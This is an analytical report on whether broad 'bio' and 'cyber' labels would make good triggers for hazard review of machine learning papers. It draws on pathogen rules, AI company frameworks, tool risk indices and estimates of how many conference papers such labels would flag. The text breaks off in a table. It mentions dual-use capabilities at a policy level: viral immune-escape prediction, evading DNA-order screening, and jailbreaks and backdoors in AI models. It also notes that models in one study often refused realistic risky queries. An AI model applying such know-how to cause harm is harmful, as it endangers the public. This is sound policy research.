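# Over-inclusiveness of Broad "Bio" and "Cyber" Triggers for Reviewing Machine Learning Research

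## What is a capability-domain trigger, and how does it differ from a list of pathogens?

A *capability-domain trigger* is a rule that sends a machine learning paper to hazard review because its subject falls in a named area such as "bio" or "cyber". It is about the simplest rule for choosing which papers to review. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its researchers publish quickly and openly, often with the code and the trained model attached. Most of that work is harmless, but some of it could help a person make a weapon or break into computer systems, so there are proposals to review hazardous AI research before publication.

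A capability-domain trigger is easy to apply, because a conference volunteer can see that a paper is about proteins without knowing whether the protein is important. But "bio" also covers models that predict protein shapes or search for new drugs, and "cyber" covers the tools companies use to look for security flaws in their own software. If hardly any of those papers are dangerous, reviewers will spend nearly all their time on harmless ones, and some researchers may decide to avoid the flagged subjects. American officials faced a version of this problem in biology two decades ago, and they mostly relied on short lists of named pathogens instead.

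### Trigger, review and decision

A review system has three steps, and each can be strict or lax independently of the others. First, a trigger determines which papers are reviewed. Next, someone with the right knowledge judges how dangerous each of those papers is. The last step is deciding whether to publish the paper as it stands, edit it, delay it or withhold it. A *flagged paper* is any paper that a trigger sends to review, regardless of the outcome.

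The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) describes a case in which a paper was flagged and reviewed but not changed. In 2005 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* accepted a mathematical model of a terrorist attack on the milk supply with botulinum toxin. A letter from a senior US health official, not a standing rule, flagged the paper. The journal delayed publication while its representatives met with the government, and the Academy's council then published the paper exactly as accepted, with a commentary by the Academy's president. In the same year the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government, reviewed a paper on the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. The board approved publication and suggested changes, but *Science* printed the paper without the suggested changes to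 the text.

So flagged research can still go ahead and be published. The National Institutes of Health's *Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy for Institutional Oversight* (2014) says that even the government's most serious label for risky biology does not in itself mean that anyone should stop the work or keep quiet about it. A flag can still delay publication, as it did for the milk paper, which came out late but unchanged.

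### The select-agent list

US law regulates the possession, use and transfer of a list of pathogens and toxins called *select agents*. The Federal Select Agent Program (2025), run jointly by the health and agriculture departments, traces the list to one incident in 1995, when a microbiologist bought three vials of the plague bacterium under false pretenses and was later convicted of mail and wire fraud. The next year, Congress passed a law that required the health department to list dangerous agents and control their transfer between laboratories. After the anthrax attacks of 2001 killed five people, two further laws barred certain people from access to the agents and required stronger regulations. The list contained 63 agents and toxins in December 2025, and 230 institutions were registered in 2024.

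The list works like a licensing system. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Registration and related security risk assessments*, with a few exemptions, nobody may possess, use or transfer a listed agent without a certificate. Each certificate covers one physical location and specific agents and activities, and lasts at most three years. People must pass an FBI check before working with the agents, and violations can lead to civil or criminal penalties.

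The list covers physical material, so it is unusually easy to tell whether a laboratory has something on it. Officials can also adjust the list one item at a time. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* records the removal of five agents in January 2025, three of them species of the bacterium *Brucella*, and the agencies may exempt a weakened strain or an inactive toxin. But the National Institutes of Health points out that the regulations do not apply to research information. A team that trains a model on published anthrax genomes and never handles the bacterium needs no certificate. The same is true of *in silico* research generally, meaning research done by computation alone.

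### Two conditions at once

US officials needed a different approach for information, and breadth was an immediate problem. "Dual use" research is legitimate research whose results could be used for good or harm, which describes almost all of the life sciences. According to the National Academies, this was why the NSABB added "of concern" to create the term *dual-use research of concern* (DURC), meaning life-science research whose results could be directly misapplied to cause serious harm. The added words were meant to limit the term to a small set of experiments.

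That definition still asks for a judgement about every project. The United States Government's *Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* (2012) therefore put two plainer conditions in front of it. A project came within the policy only if it involved one of 15 listed agents and toxins, and also produced, aimed at or could reasonably be expected to produce one of seven effects. The 15 were all select agents already, among them Ebola virus, the smallpox viruses, the anthrax bacterium and highly pathogenic avian influenza. The effects were:

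- making the agent more harmful;
- defeating immunity or a vaccine without a clinical or agricultural justification;
- making the agent resist treatment or escape detection;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making a population more susceptible to it;
- bringing back an extinct or eradicated agent from the list.

The policy covers a project only if it involves one of the 15 listed agents and has one of the seven listed effects. A project to build a better diagnostic test for Ebola involves a listed agent but normally has none of the effects, so it is not covered. In 2001, Australian researchers reported a strain of mousepox that killed even vaccinated mice, which looks very much like the second effect on the list. But mousepox is not one of the 15 agents, so the policy, had it existed, would not have covered the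 work. The avian influenza papers of 2011, which reported mutations that let H5N1 spread through the air between mammals, meet both conditions. In practice, the set of projects that meet both conditions will be a good deal smaller than either the set involving the 15 agents or the set with one of the seven effects.

The United States Government's *Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* (2014) applied the same two conditions to universities and other institutions with federal funding. The lead scientist had to notify a committee of at least five people as soon as a project involved a listed agent, even if none of the seven effects applied, and had to say whether any did. If the committee found that none did, its review ended. Otherwise, it judged whether the project met the definition of DURC. If so, the project needed a plan for reducing the risk,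 which the funding agency had to approve. This resembles a *two-stage screen*, in which a quick first check of many papers is followed by expert review of the few it flags, but the policy screened whole projects, well before anyone had written a paper. The possible decisions ranged from changing the experiment, to limiting how and when the results were communicated, to requesting redaction, classifying the research or ending its funding.

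Before settling the 2014 policy, officials asked the public whether it should cover all select agents, all microbes or all life sciences, and whether it should include computer modelling of the listed agents. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) reports that, of 18 comments on widening the scope, 11 preferred the proposed scope or a narrower one and seven favoured expansion. Eight warned that expansion would hurt research. One institution, which already reviewed all of its recombinant-DNA and high-containment work, expected no extra burden. Two comments supported adding in silico experiments, and another suggested dropping the list of agents and keeping the seven effects.

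The government kept both conditions and limited the policy to work that directly involved the agents in unweakened form. The policy would not have covered a calculation about toxin in milk. The 18 comments are a very small, self-selected sample, and the stated reason for the narrow scope was administrative, because many institutions had never done this kind of oversight. Officials said they might widen the scope later. A new policy superseded both documents in 2024, and since July 2026 federal funding rules have depended on whether work is *dangerous gain-of-function research* (DGOF), a category of pathogen research defined by outcomes instead of a list.

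### Two ways for a trigger to go wrong

A trigger is *under-inclusive* if it fails to flag work that poses a serious hazard, as in the case of the mousepox experiment. It is *over-inclusive* if it flags work that poses no such hazard, such as a "bio" rule that sends a model for predicting the side effects of heart drugs to review. The same rule can easily do both. It might flag the heart-drug model but miss a paper on planning chemical syntheses that its authors had filed under robotics.

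Two measures from statistics put numbers on these failures. *Precision* is the share of flagged papers that are hazardous, and *recall* is the share of hazardous papers that are flagged:

precision = hazardous papers flagged ÷ all papers flagged

recall = hazardous papers flagged ÷ all hazardous papers

Suppose, with invented figures, that a conference receives 1,000 papers and 10 of them are hazardous. A broad trigger flags 300 papers, including nine of the 10. Its recall is 90%, but its precision is only 3%, so reviewers read 291 harmless papers to find nine hazardous ones. A narrow trigger flags six papers, four of them hazardous, which raises precision to 67% but lowers recall to 40%. Which trigger is better depends on how the harm of missing a hazardous paper compares with the burden of reviewing a harmless one. Precision and recall also change with the definition of "hazardous", which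 is disputed.

Neither measure covers what happens before researchers submit a paper, so both miss projects that are abandoned early. A *chilling effect* occurs when researchers avoid permitted work because the rules around it are burdensome or uncertain. For example, a doctoral student might drop a project on viral proteins because a review could outlast her funding.

### Where "bio" and "cyber" come from

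Unlike the pathogen lists, the AI labels come from documents in which AI companies say how they will test their own models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic issued its first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* named four areas of risk to track, and the first two were cybersecurity and "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats). In discussions of AI, "bio" is often shorthand for the biological part of CBRN.

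In these documents a label always comes with a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) divides CBRN risk into three tiers. A model reaches the middle tier if it can give people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered them. The top cyber tier includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a similar threshold for weapons, which a model crosses if it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and deploy a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its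 forthcoming Astra model. It based that judgment on test results and expert assessments, not on whether Astra was "about" security.

A capability-domain trigger uses a label from AI companies' frameworks, such as "bio" or "cyber", without the threshold that goes with it. It therefore covers a whole subject, most of which was never the companies' concern. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a later version of the 2023 document, describes biological capabilities as a source of "discoveries and cures" in the same sentence that mentions weapons. The borrowing is understandable because the labels have spread well beyond the companies. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the company frameworks as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

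Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, find that developers and policymakers have no clear and consistently applied account of which model capabilities create the greatest biological risks. They note that predicting a protein's structure, designing a working protein and producing a viable organism are separate achievements, and they warn against treating everything a biological model generates as equally worrying. This warning applies at least as strongly to a rule that sorts papers by field.

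### Does anyone use a domain label alone?

The capability-domain trigger is best treated as a proposal. No US policy on dual-use research has ever sent work to review merely for being biology, and in 2014 officials decided against covering all of biology. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) reported in November that Congress had also passed no legislation giving agencies broad authority over AI in the biological sciences.

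Conferences review some papers for harm on grounds other than capability domain. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, sends individual submissions to ethics reviewers after someone flags them, and promises in its *2026 Call for Ethics Reviewers* (2026) not to label those papers publicly. Under NeurIPS's *Code of Ethics*, models with a high risk of misuse or dual use should be released with safeguards, whatever their field. Editors of the major life-science journals agreed in the early 2000s that some information was too dangerous to publish, but added that "we cannot capture it with lists or definitions". As of 2017, the National Academies found no agreed guidelines for when a journal should modify or refuse such a paper. The company frameworks classify models rather than papers.

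This doesn't prove that nobody uses a domain label as a publication trigger. There are thousands of journals and funders, and a company can sort its own draft papers by subject without telling anyone. But there is no well-documented case, so most of the evidence about what such a trigger would do comes by analogy from pathogen rules, export controls and the safeguards on AI models. These analogies are imperfect. Pathogen rules impose a heavier burden, since a laboratory with a select agent faces inspections and possible prosecution, while a researcher whose paper is flagged faces a review and a delay. They also cover far fewer groups. A list of 63 agents directly binds a few hundred institutions, and a "bio" trigger would reach every machine learning group that works on a protein.

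## Which machine learning papers would the labels "bio" and "cyber" cover?

A "bio" or "cyber" label could describe a paper's subject, what someone could do with its method, or what its model can demonstrably do. These categories cover very different amounts of research, and a proposal to review "bio papers" could mean any of them.

The *subject reading* covers any paper about biology or security, and is the simplest form of the capability-domain trigger. The *method reading* covers a paper only if its method could add to a harmful capability, such as making a virus better at escaping immunity, so applying this reading requires some knowledge of weapons or hacking. The *demonstration reading* covers a paper only if the model itself shows the harmful capability, either in the paper's own results or in a separate test. The thresholds in the AI companies' frameworks are closest to this third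 reading.

The method reading is hard to apply narrowly, because almost anything in biology could conceivably contribute to harm. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) lists at least one misuse scenario for each of eight types of *biological design tool*, meaning an AI model trained on biological data to predict or design molecules, sequences or organisms. The eight types include vaccine design. A reviewer who asks only whether misuse is conceivable will therefore flag nearly everything that the subject reading flags.

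To narrow the set of papers, the reviewer has to ask how much each method would add to biosecurity risk. Carter and Butchello name three features that raise the risk: training on new experimental data instead of public data, producing designs unlike anything known, and working across many kinds of organism. They also say that many tools add little risk, and they would leave tools in the lowest of their four risk levels open to everyone.

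### Biology papers

A protein is a chain of amino acids folded into a shape that largely determines what it does. AlphaFold 2 (2021) predicts the shape from the chain, and AlphaFold 3 (2024) also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and with small molecules such as drugs. The subject reading covers AlphaFold, but AlphaFold ranks low on the method reading. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025) suggests that designing entirely new proteins could create greater hazards than predicting protein shapes.

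DiffDock (2022) does a related task called docking, which means predicting how a small molecule will attach to a protein. This helps drug developers decide what to test. Carter and Butchello's example of a "very low" risk tool is a similar model, which predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules. But Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, set aside tools that only display, annotate or analyse existing biological material, and treat tools that predict or design as riskier. DiffDock would arguably be in the riskier group.

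The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) is an easier case. It describes a 2025 model that proposed a new hypothesis about how cancer cells behave, which could lead to new therapies. The label "bio" would cover this paper only if the label refers to subject matter.

A toxicity model estimates whether a compound will harm the liver, for example, so that a company can drop it before it reaches patients. The same scores can be used to find the most toxic compounds, and researchers have made a drug-discovery model favour toxic molecules by reversing its objective. The method reading can therefore cover toxicity prediction, even though its main purpose is safety. On the subject reading, "bio" covers it only if the label includes chemistry.

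Protein design is harder to classify. A *binder* is a protein designed to stick to a chosen target. Rivera cites antivenom as one of the benefits of machine learning here, and a 2025 paper in *Nature* reported designed proteins that neutralise lethal snake-venom toxins. A keyword search for "toxin" would find that paper. The method reading would also cover it, because someone could apply the same method to a different target, but the paper demonstrated a treatment. Binder design is also improving quickly. Chan and colleagues report that AlphaProteo produced binders 3 to 300 times stronger than earlier methods did, across seven target proteins. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, describes early-2026 binders made with the design tool RFdiffusion as comparable to therapeutic antibodies. However, the experts cited in NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) saw steady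 refinement in the period, not a fundamental shift.

Protein language models learn patterns from many protein sequences, much as a chatbot learns from text. One such model, ESM3, generated a working fluorescent protein that shared only 58% of its sequence with the closest known fluorescent protein. Lee and colleagues see a risk that someone could use ESM3 to help disguise a harmful protein from the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The method reading therefore covers ESM3.

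The answer is less clear under the demonstration reading, partly because ESM3 has more than one version. The developers trained the open version without proteins unique to viruses, and Rivera reports that it was much worse at predicting viral fitness than a similar version trained on unfiltered data. The two versions would count the same under the subject reading.

The genome model Evo 2 was trained on about nine trillion DNA letters from all domains of life. In 2025, researchers used the Evo models to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, not people, and 16 of the viruses worked in the laboratory. According to Chan and colleagues, no published study has yet shown AI designing a new human pathogen that was then made and tested. If that is the harmful capability in question, the demonstration reading currently covers no published biology paper.

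A hazard trigger would cover a few papers if the threshold were lower, for example if the model only had to perform one task that a weapons project might need. EVEscape predicts which mutations would help a virus escape antibodies. Vaccine developers want to know this in advance, and so might someone choosing mutations for a weapon. The trigger might also cover a follow-up study of Evo 2, whose developers had left viruses known to infect humans out of its training data. Chan and colleagues describe how other researchers trained the model further on data from 110 harmful human viruses, after which it had a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that evade immunity. The study showed that leaving out data is not enough to make an open model safe. A hazard trigger would have flagged this study, and probably should have, even though it is useful safety research.

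### Security papers

The methods behind security papers have less exotic names, but nearly all of them help both sides.

*Fuzzing* means feeding a program huge numbers of odd or broken inputs and recording which ones make it crash. A machine learning model can pick inputs that are more likely to reach untested parts of the code. *Vulnerability detection* models scan code and flag places that probably contain a security flaw. Software companies use both on their own products, but an attacker can use them on other people's, so the label "cyber" covers both if it is read to include methods an attacker could use.

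*Malware classification* means training a program on examples of harmful and ordinary files to label new ones, as antivirus software does. Its use is overwhelmingly defensive. An attacker might use a classifier to check whether malware would be detected, but a reviewer would have to apply the method reading very broadly to cover every classifier for that reason.

*Automated patching* systems write a repair for a flaw and test whether the software still works. This carries some risk, because a system usually has to analyze a flaw before repairing it, and a published patch can show attackers where the flaw is in copies that haven't been updated. Still, it would be odd to treat a paper on repairing software as hazardous for that reason.

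On the demonstration reading, whether a paper is covered depends largely on what the model did in its tests. A detector that finds old, repaired flaws in a standard set of examples falls far below the companies' thresholds. An agent that finds unknown flaws in widely used software and exploits them without help might cross one, even though the two papers' titles could differ by only a word or two.

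The table sorts nine biology papers and five common types of paper. Several placements are debatable. "In part" means that the model performs one task that a harmful project might need, though that task alone is far from enough to make a weapon.

| Paper or type of paper | Subject reading | Method reading | Demonstration reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 (structure prediction) | Yes | No | No |
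| DiffDock (docking) | Yes | No | No |
| Cancer-cell hypothesis model | Yes | No | No |
| Snake-venom binders | Yes | Yes | No |
| ESM3 (protein language model) | Yes | Yes | Not clearly |
| Bacteriophage genomes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Evo 2 trained further on human viruses | Yes | Yes | In part |
| EVEscape (viral mutations) | Yes | Yes | In part |
| AI-redesigned proteins and DNA screening | Yes | Yes | In part |
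| *Toxicity prediction* | If "bio" includes chemistry | Yes | No |
| *Fuzzing* | Yes | Yes | Depends on what it finds |
| *Malware classification* | Yes | No | No |
| *Vulnerability detection* | Yes | Yes | Depends on what it finds |
| *Automated patching* | Yes | Weakly | No |

The subject reading covers all nine individual papers, the method reading covers six, and the demonstration reading covers three at most. The drop is almost certainly steeper among actual submissions, because this sample is full of famous and worrying papers. A random batch of biology submissions would contain many more papers like the cancer model and far fewer like EVEscape.

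### Why the labels separate hazard from benefit badly

In one paper from the table, researchers at Microsoft tested the software that DNA suppliers use to spot dangerous orders and found that it missed some AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins. Rivera reports that several popular screening tools missed more than 10% of these versions, and that developers then updated the tools. The finding was both hazardous and useful because it exposed a gap. *Science* published the study, while the researchers arranged tiered access to the riskier data and tools. A "bio" label would have sent the paper to review but would not have helped the reviewers reach that arrangement.

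Security research runs into this problem constantly, because finding a flaw is the first step in fixing it. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report warns that it can be hard to restrict harmful cyber uses without slowing defensive work, such as agents that find flaws before attackers do. In biology, as Rivera points out, someone still has to make and test a designed molecule, and many designs fail. Exploiting a software flaw takes no laboratory work, which probably makes the most dangerous security papers more immediately usable than the most dangerous biology papers, and also makes the defensive papers more immediately useful.

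Subject labels can miss hazards too, because general-purpose models increasingly do specialist work. Chan and colleagues describe ABC-Bench, a test on which every AI agent they evaluated did better than the median human expert at tasks including designing DNA fragments and evading DNA screening. A paper introducing a better general agent might never mention biology. Lee and colleagues asked seven language models to choose the right biological design tool for various jobs, and many scored around 80% when the question only described a function. Scores fell when the question described a realistic project with some risk attached, and some models often refused to answer. Agents could also run two such tools, EVEscape and ESM3, though most did so unreliably.

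Some developers already test models for biological risk, whatever subject the models are built for. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes biological tests on a model built for writing code. The model did no better than comparable open models, and the report concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add to the risk of a biological or chemical catastrophe. A "bio" label that covered only research about biology would not have prompted these tests.

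Hardly anyone tests models for dangerous capabilities, so a reviewer who applied the demonstration reading strictly would pass most papers simply because nobody had checked. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covered 1,196 models, most of them released since September 2024, and found reports of such tests for only 2.3%. General-purpose frontier language models made up 68% of that group. Specialist tools often have few tests available. Wheeler (2025), in *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, found no publicly reported direct tests of the misuse potential of biological design tools, and Rivera notes that their varied inputs and outputs make a common test hard to build.

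Whether a model has demonstrated a dangerous capability also depends on the test. In one 2026 study that Chan and colleagues cite, novices with a language model were about four times as accurate on computer-based biosecurity tasks as novices with only the internet. But in a randomised study of 153 people, access to language models did not significantly help novices complete laboratory tasks related to making viruses. The models may or may not have shown a dangerous capability, depending on whether that capability includes laboratory work.

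A measurable criterion, such as the amount of computation used to train a model, could replace the label but might miss the more hazardous models. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological data. AlphaFold 3 was above the threshold. By Rivera's figures, RFdiffusion used roughly 650 times less computation and would have fallen below it, although RFdiffusion can design new proteins and is arguably the more hazardous of the two.

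### Surveys of misuse risk

The most relevant survey is the *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools*, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published in September 2025. Zakaria (2026) reports in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that the researchers found 1,131 tools through a literature search, expert suggestions and targeted searching (Chan and colleagues give the figure as 1,107). They then shortlisted 367 that might have frontier capabilities and chose 57 of these to rate, so as to cover a range of tasks, designs and potential misuses.

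Each of the 57 tools received a combined score for its misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 (23%) were rated "Red", the level of highest concern, and 15 (26%) "Amber", which calls for case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 (51%) got the lowest rating and needed no immediate action. Several of the Red tools had capabilities such as predicting which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity.

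The 23% figure covers only the 57 tools that were scored, so it doesn't show that 23% of biology papers are hazardous. The researchers deliberately picked advanced tools, and about half of even those fell in the lowest group. The 13 Red tools make up about 1% of all 1,131, but the true share could be higher because nobody scored the other 1,074. Those are probably safer on average, since the selection favoured capable tools, but some could still be hazardous.

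The index is best understood as a graded version of the method reading. It records expert judgement about what a tool could contribute, and a Red rating does not mean that anyone has used the tool to make something dangerous. Lee and colleagues report that the tools it marked as high priority included EVEscape and ESM3. Carter and Butchello, however, give a general protein or genome model without experimental validation as their example of "low" risk. ESM3 is a general protein model, but researchers have made and tested at least one of its designs, so it might rank higher than "low" on their scale, though it isn't obvious that it would reach the top.

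These ratings reflect a wider disagreement about how much such tools matter. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) describes one group of researchers who think that current biological tools are highly capable but unlikely to add to real-world risk, and another who expect AI to help malicious people considerably. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found the research on both chatbots and biological tools immature and often speculative. Evidence about chatbots has since improved, but tests of specialist tools remain scarce. Some of the existing evidence is reassuring. NTI reports that large biological models still struggle to predict the effects of viral mutations, although tools built for a specific task often do better.

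A narrower subject label might not help. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, a paper written at a hackathon, say that protein engineering had more tools needing immediate action than any other category in the index. But protein engineering and small-molecule design are the two largest categories in Epoch AI's database and together make up nearly half of its models, so a "protein engineering" trigger would still catch many ordinary papers. Training data may be more informative. Of the 1,009 models whose training data Epoch AI could identify, only 38 used GISAID, a collection of influenza and coronavirus sequences, while 159 used the Protein Data Bank, a general archive of protein structures.

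These surveys also count tools, whereas a publication trigger would apply to papers. Epoch AI's search began with about 34,000 candidate papers, most of which did not describe a new model of the right kind. An index of tools would omit a paper that offered a dataset, compared existing tools or put one of them to a new use. One tool can also lead to many papers. Epoch AI found 58 models built on versions of ESM-2, an earlier protein language model, and a reviewer would have to decide whether each added to the original's risk.

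The index gives weight to a tool's maturity and availability, which are much easier to judge once people are using it. A reviewer with an unpublished draft has only a description and some results, and may have to decide whether the trained model should be released at all. Eight of the 13 Red tools were already fully open source when the index came out, so a review before publication would have been the last chance to restrict access to them.

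## How many papers would be flagged, and how many of those would be hazardous?

A "bio" or "cyber" label would flag several thousand papers a year at the main machine learning conferences, and tens of thousands more if it also covered ordinary biology preprints. Nobody knows how many of those papers are hazardous. The closest thing to a measurement comes from a language model that classified roughly 1% of biology preprints as touching on something worrying, including legitimate public health research.

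### Security and biology preprints

Machine learning researchers usually post drafts on arXiv, an open server for *preprints*, or papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. Authors choose a main category for each paper and can cross-list it in others. arXiv's *Authors and titles for 2025* lists 7,924 entries in the cryptography and security category. That total may include cross-lists, as the equivalent biology listing, *Authors and titles for October 2025* (2025), does. *Article statistics for 2025* counts 136,823 papers in computer science as a whole, plus 15,395 cross-listed from other fields. Security therefore made up between 5% and 6% of computer science papers on arXiv.

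Many of those papers are not about machine learning. Of the first 50 in the security listing, 19 also carry an artificial intelligence or machine learning tag, and about ten more have neural networks, language models or something similar in their titles. If the same proportions held all year, a "cyber" trigger limited to machine learning would have flagged roughly 3,000 to 4,600 arXiv papers in 2025. This estimate rests on only 50 papers from the first days of January, so the true figure could easily lie outside that range.

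The titles give some idea of what the label would catch. Several of the 50 papers describe ways to detect network intrusions or ransomware. One is about anti-counterfeiting tags with hidden QR codes, and another is about blockchain and Islamic finance. About half a dozen titles mention an attack, but always on a machine learning model, such as tricking a chatbot into ignoring its rules. None mentions a new way to break into ordinary software. The closest is a paper on using language models to find flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Most of these papers would be hard to turn into a weapon, although a paper with a dull title can still contain an alarming method.

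If "cyber" includes cryptography, the trigger would also cover papers outside arXiv. *All papers in 2026*, the listing for IACR's cryptography preprint archive, had 2,668 entries partway through the year, including proofs about what certain encryption schemes cannot do.

The pool of biology papers on arXiv is smaller. The quantitative biology page, also titled *Article statistics for 2025*, counts 3,229 papers and 1,854 cross-lists, a total of 5,083. That total is an upper limit because it includes papers that don't use machine learning. If a quarter to a half of the papers use it, which is a guess, the trigger would flag about 1,300 to 2,500 a year. The pool does not seem to be growing. *Article statistics for 2026* lists 708 papers and cross-lists for January and February 2026, compared with 712 in the same months of 2025.

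### Conference submissions

The conferences have grown much faster. NeurIPS submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). It accepted 5,290 of the 2025 submissions (NeurIPS, 2025). The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) received 11,603 submissions in 2025 and 19,525 in 2026 (ICLR, 2026). The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 12,107 submissions in 2025, by the count in Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview*, and accepted 3,260 papers for its main track (ICML, 2025). An encyclopedia article, *International Conference on Machine Learning*, puts ICML's 2026 submissions at 24,371. On these figures, ICLR and ICML together received about 85% more papers in 2026 than in 2025.

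No conference publishes a count of biology papers or of security papers, so both have to come from rougher categories. The blogger abinzzz (2026) tallied accepted papers by the official area they were filed under. At ICLR in 2025 and 2026 combined, 398 of 9,054 papers (4.4%) were in an area for the physical sciences, which includes biology. At NeurIPS 2025, 325 of 5,286 (6.1%) were in machine learning for the sciences. Both areas include physics and chemistry, so their counts overstate biology, but they also miss biology papers filed elsewhere. A paper on a protein generator, for example, might well be filed under "generative models". ICLR also has a separate area for neuroscience and cognitive science, with another 179 papers, and a reviewer would have to decide whether those count as "bio".

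Security papers are even harder to count. PIRA Blog's *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* (2026) sorted 5,410 posters from that conference into overlapping themes. It put 334 (6.2%) under security attacks, backdoors and poisoning, and 953 (17.6%) under safety, alignment and jailbreaks. A backdoor is a hidden weakness that someone trains into a model, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions. The total depends heavily on whether attacks on AI models count as "cyber", and also on the counting method. When abinzzz counted each ICLR paper only once, by its official area, the area for alignment, fairness, safety and privacy held 8.3% of accepted papers.

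The table applies these shares to each conference's submissions, since a review before publication would presumably start with them. The shares are 4.4% to 6.1% in the science column and 6.2% to 17.6% in the security column.

| Conference | Submissions | Biology and other sciences | Security, narrow to wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | 11,603 | 510–710 | 720–2,040 |
| ICML 2025 | 12,107 | 530–740 | 750–2,130 |
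| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 950–1,330 | 1,330–3,800 |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 860–1,200 | 1,210–3,440 |
| ICML 2026 | 24,371 | 1,070–1,500 | 1,500–4,290 |

For the three conferences in 2025, that comes to roughly 2,000 to 2,800 science papers and 2,800 to 8,000 security papers. The real ranges are wider, because the shares come from accepted papers at one or two conferences and may not hold for submissions or for the other conferences. The totals also count some papers more than once, since authors often send a rejected paper to the next conference. The conference figures can't be added to the arXiv ones, because many papers appear in both.

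A single company would have far fewer flagged papers. Google Research's *Google at ICML 2026* (2026) lists over 130 accepted papers. If the same shares applied, six to eight of them would be in the sciences and eight to 23 in security. A company could plausibly have someone read all of those, even if a conference with the same rule would struggle.

### How much the wording matters

The choice of filter terms can greatly change the share of papers flagged. *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (Meng and Zhang, 2025) tested three filters on CORD-19, a collection of research papers about coronaviruses. The filters were designed to remove risky material from language models' training data, not to choose papers for review, but the task is similar. The narrowest filter, a short list of terms meant to be precise, removed 0.46% of the collection. The widest, which combined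 all the terms, removed 70.40%, about 150 times as much.

CORD-19 is an extreme case because nearly every paper in it mentions a dangerous family of viruses, while a general biology collection is more varied. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) gives the subjects that authors assigned to biology preprints. Neuroscience is the largest at about 13%, followed by smaller subjects such as microbiology at about 10% and bioengineering and synthetic biology at about 2%. Ecology and plant biology are each larger than bioengineering. A plain "bio" label would send all of these preprints to review, including the few on fossils.

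### The bioRxiv screening study

The most detailed evidence comes from *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which screened 52,713 English-language preprints from 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology. The screen had two stages, both using only titles and abstracts.

The first stage was a keyword filter for the names of agents, technical protocols and policy terms taken from the 2024 US policy on dual-use research and the control list of the Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. The filter kept 2,361 preprints, or 4.5%. Some of its terms are very specific, such as the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus, but others are broad. The list includes SARS-CoV-2, all influenza A viruses, several plant pathogens and, as a synonym for a disease of pigs, the whole enterovirus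 genus.

In the second stage, a language model, GPT-4.1, scored the 1,000 most recent of those 2,361 preprints. It used 17 criteria in three groups:

- nine for DURC, such as making a pathogen more virulent or changing which species it infects;
- three for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPP), a category in the 2024 policy;
- five for what the study calls governance, such as giving exact infectious doses or production methods.

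The model scored each preprint from 0 to 5 on every criterion three times, with the criteria in a different order each time. Sharma and colleagues averaged the three scores for each criterion and counted a preprint as flagged if any average was at least 3.

GPT-4.1 flagged 232 of the 1,000 preprints. Of these, 114 reached the threshold on a DURC criterion, 142 on a PEPP criterion and 53 on a governance criterion. It flagged 56 for both DURC and PEPP, and 13 for all three. The most common DURC flags were for changes in host range (3.5% of the 1,000) and in the tissues a pathogen infects (3.1%). Scores above 3 were much rarer.

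If the other 1,361 preprints that passed the filter resemble the 1,000, the screen would have flagged about 550 over the two years, or 1% of the original 52,713. The table compares that estimate with those for wider and narrower rules. Its second row uses the subject shares for microbiology and bioengineering given above.

| Rule | Preprints flagged, 2024–2025 | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| "Bio" label | 52,713 | 100% |
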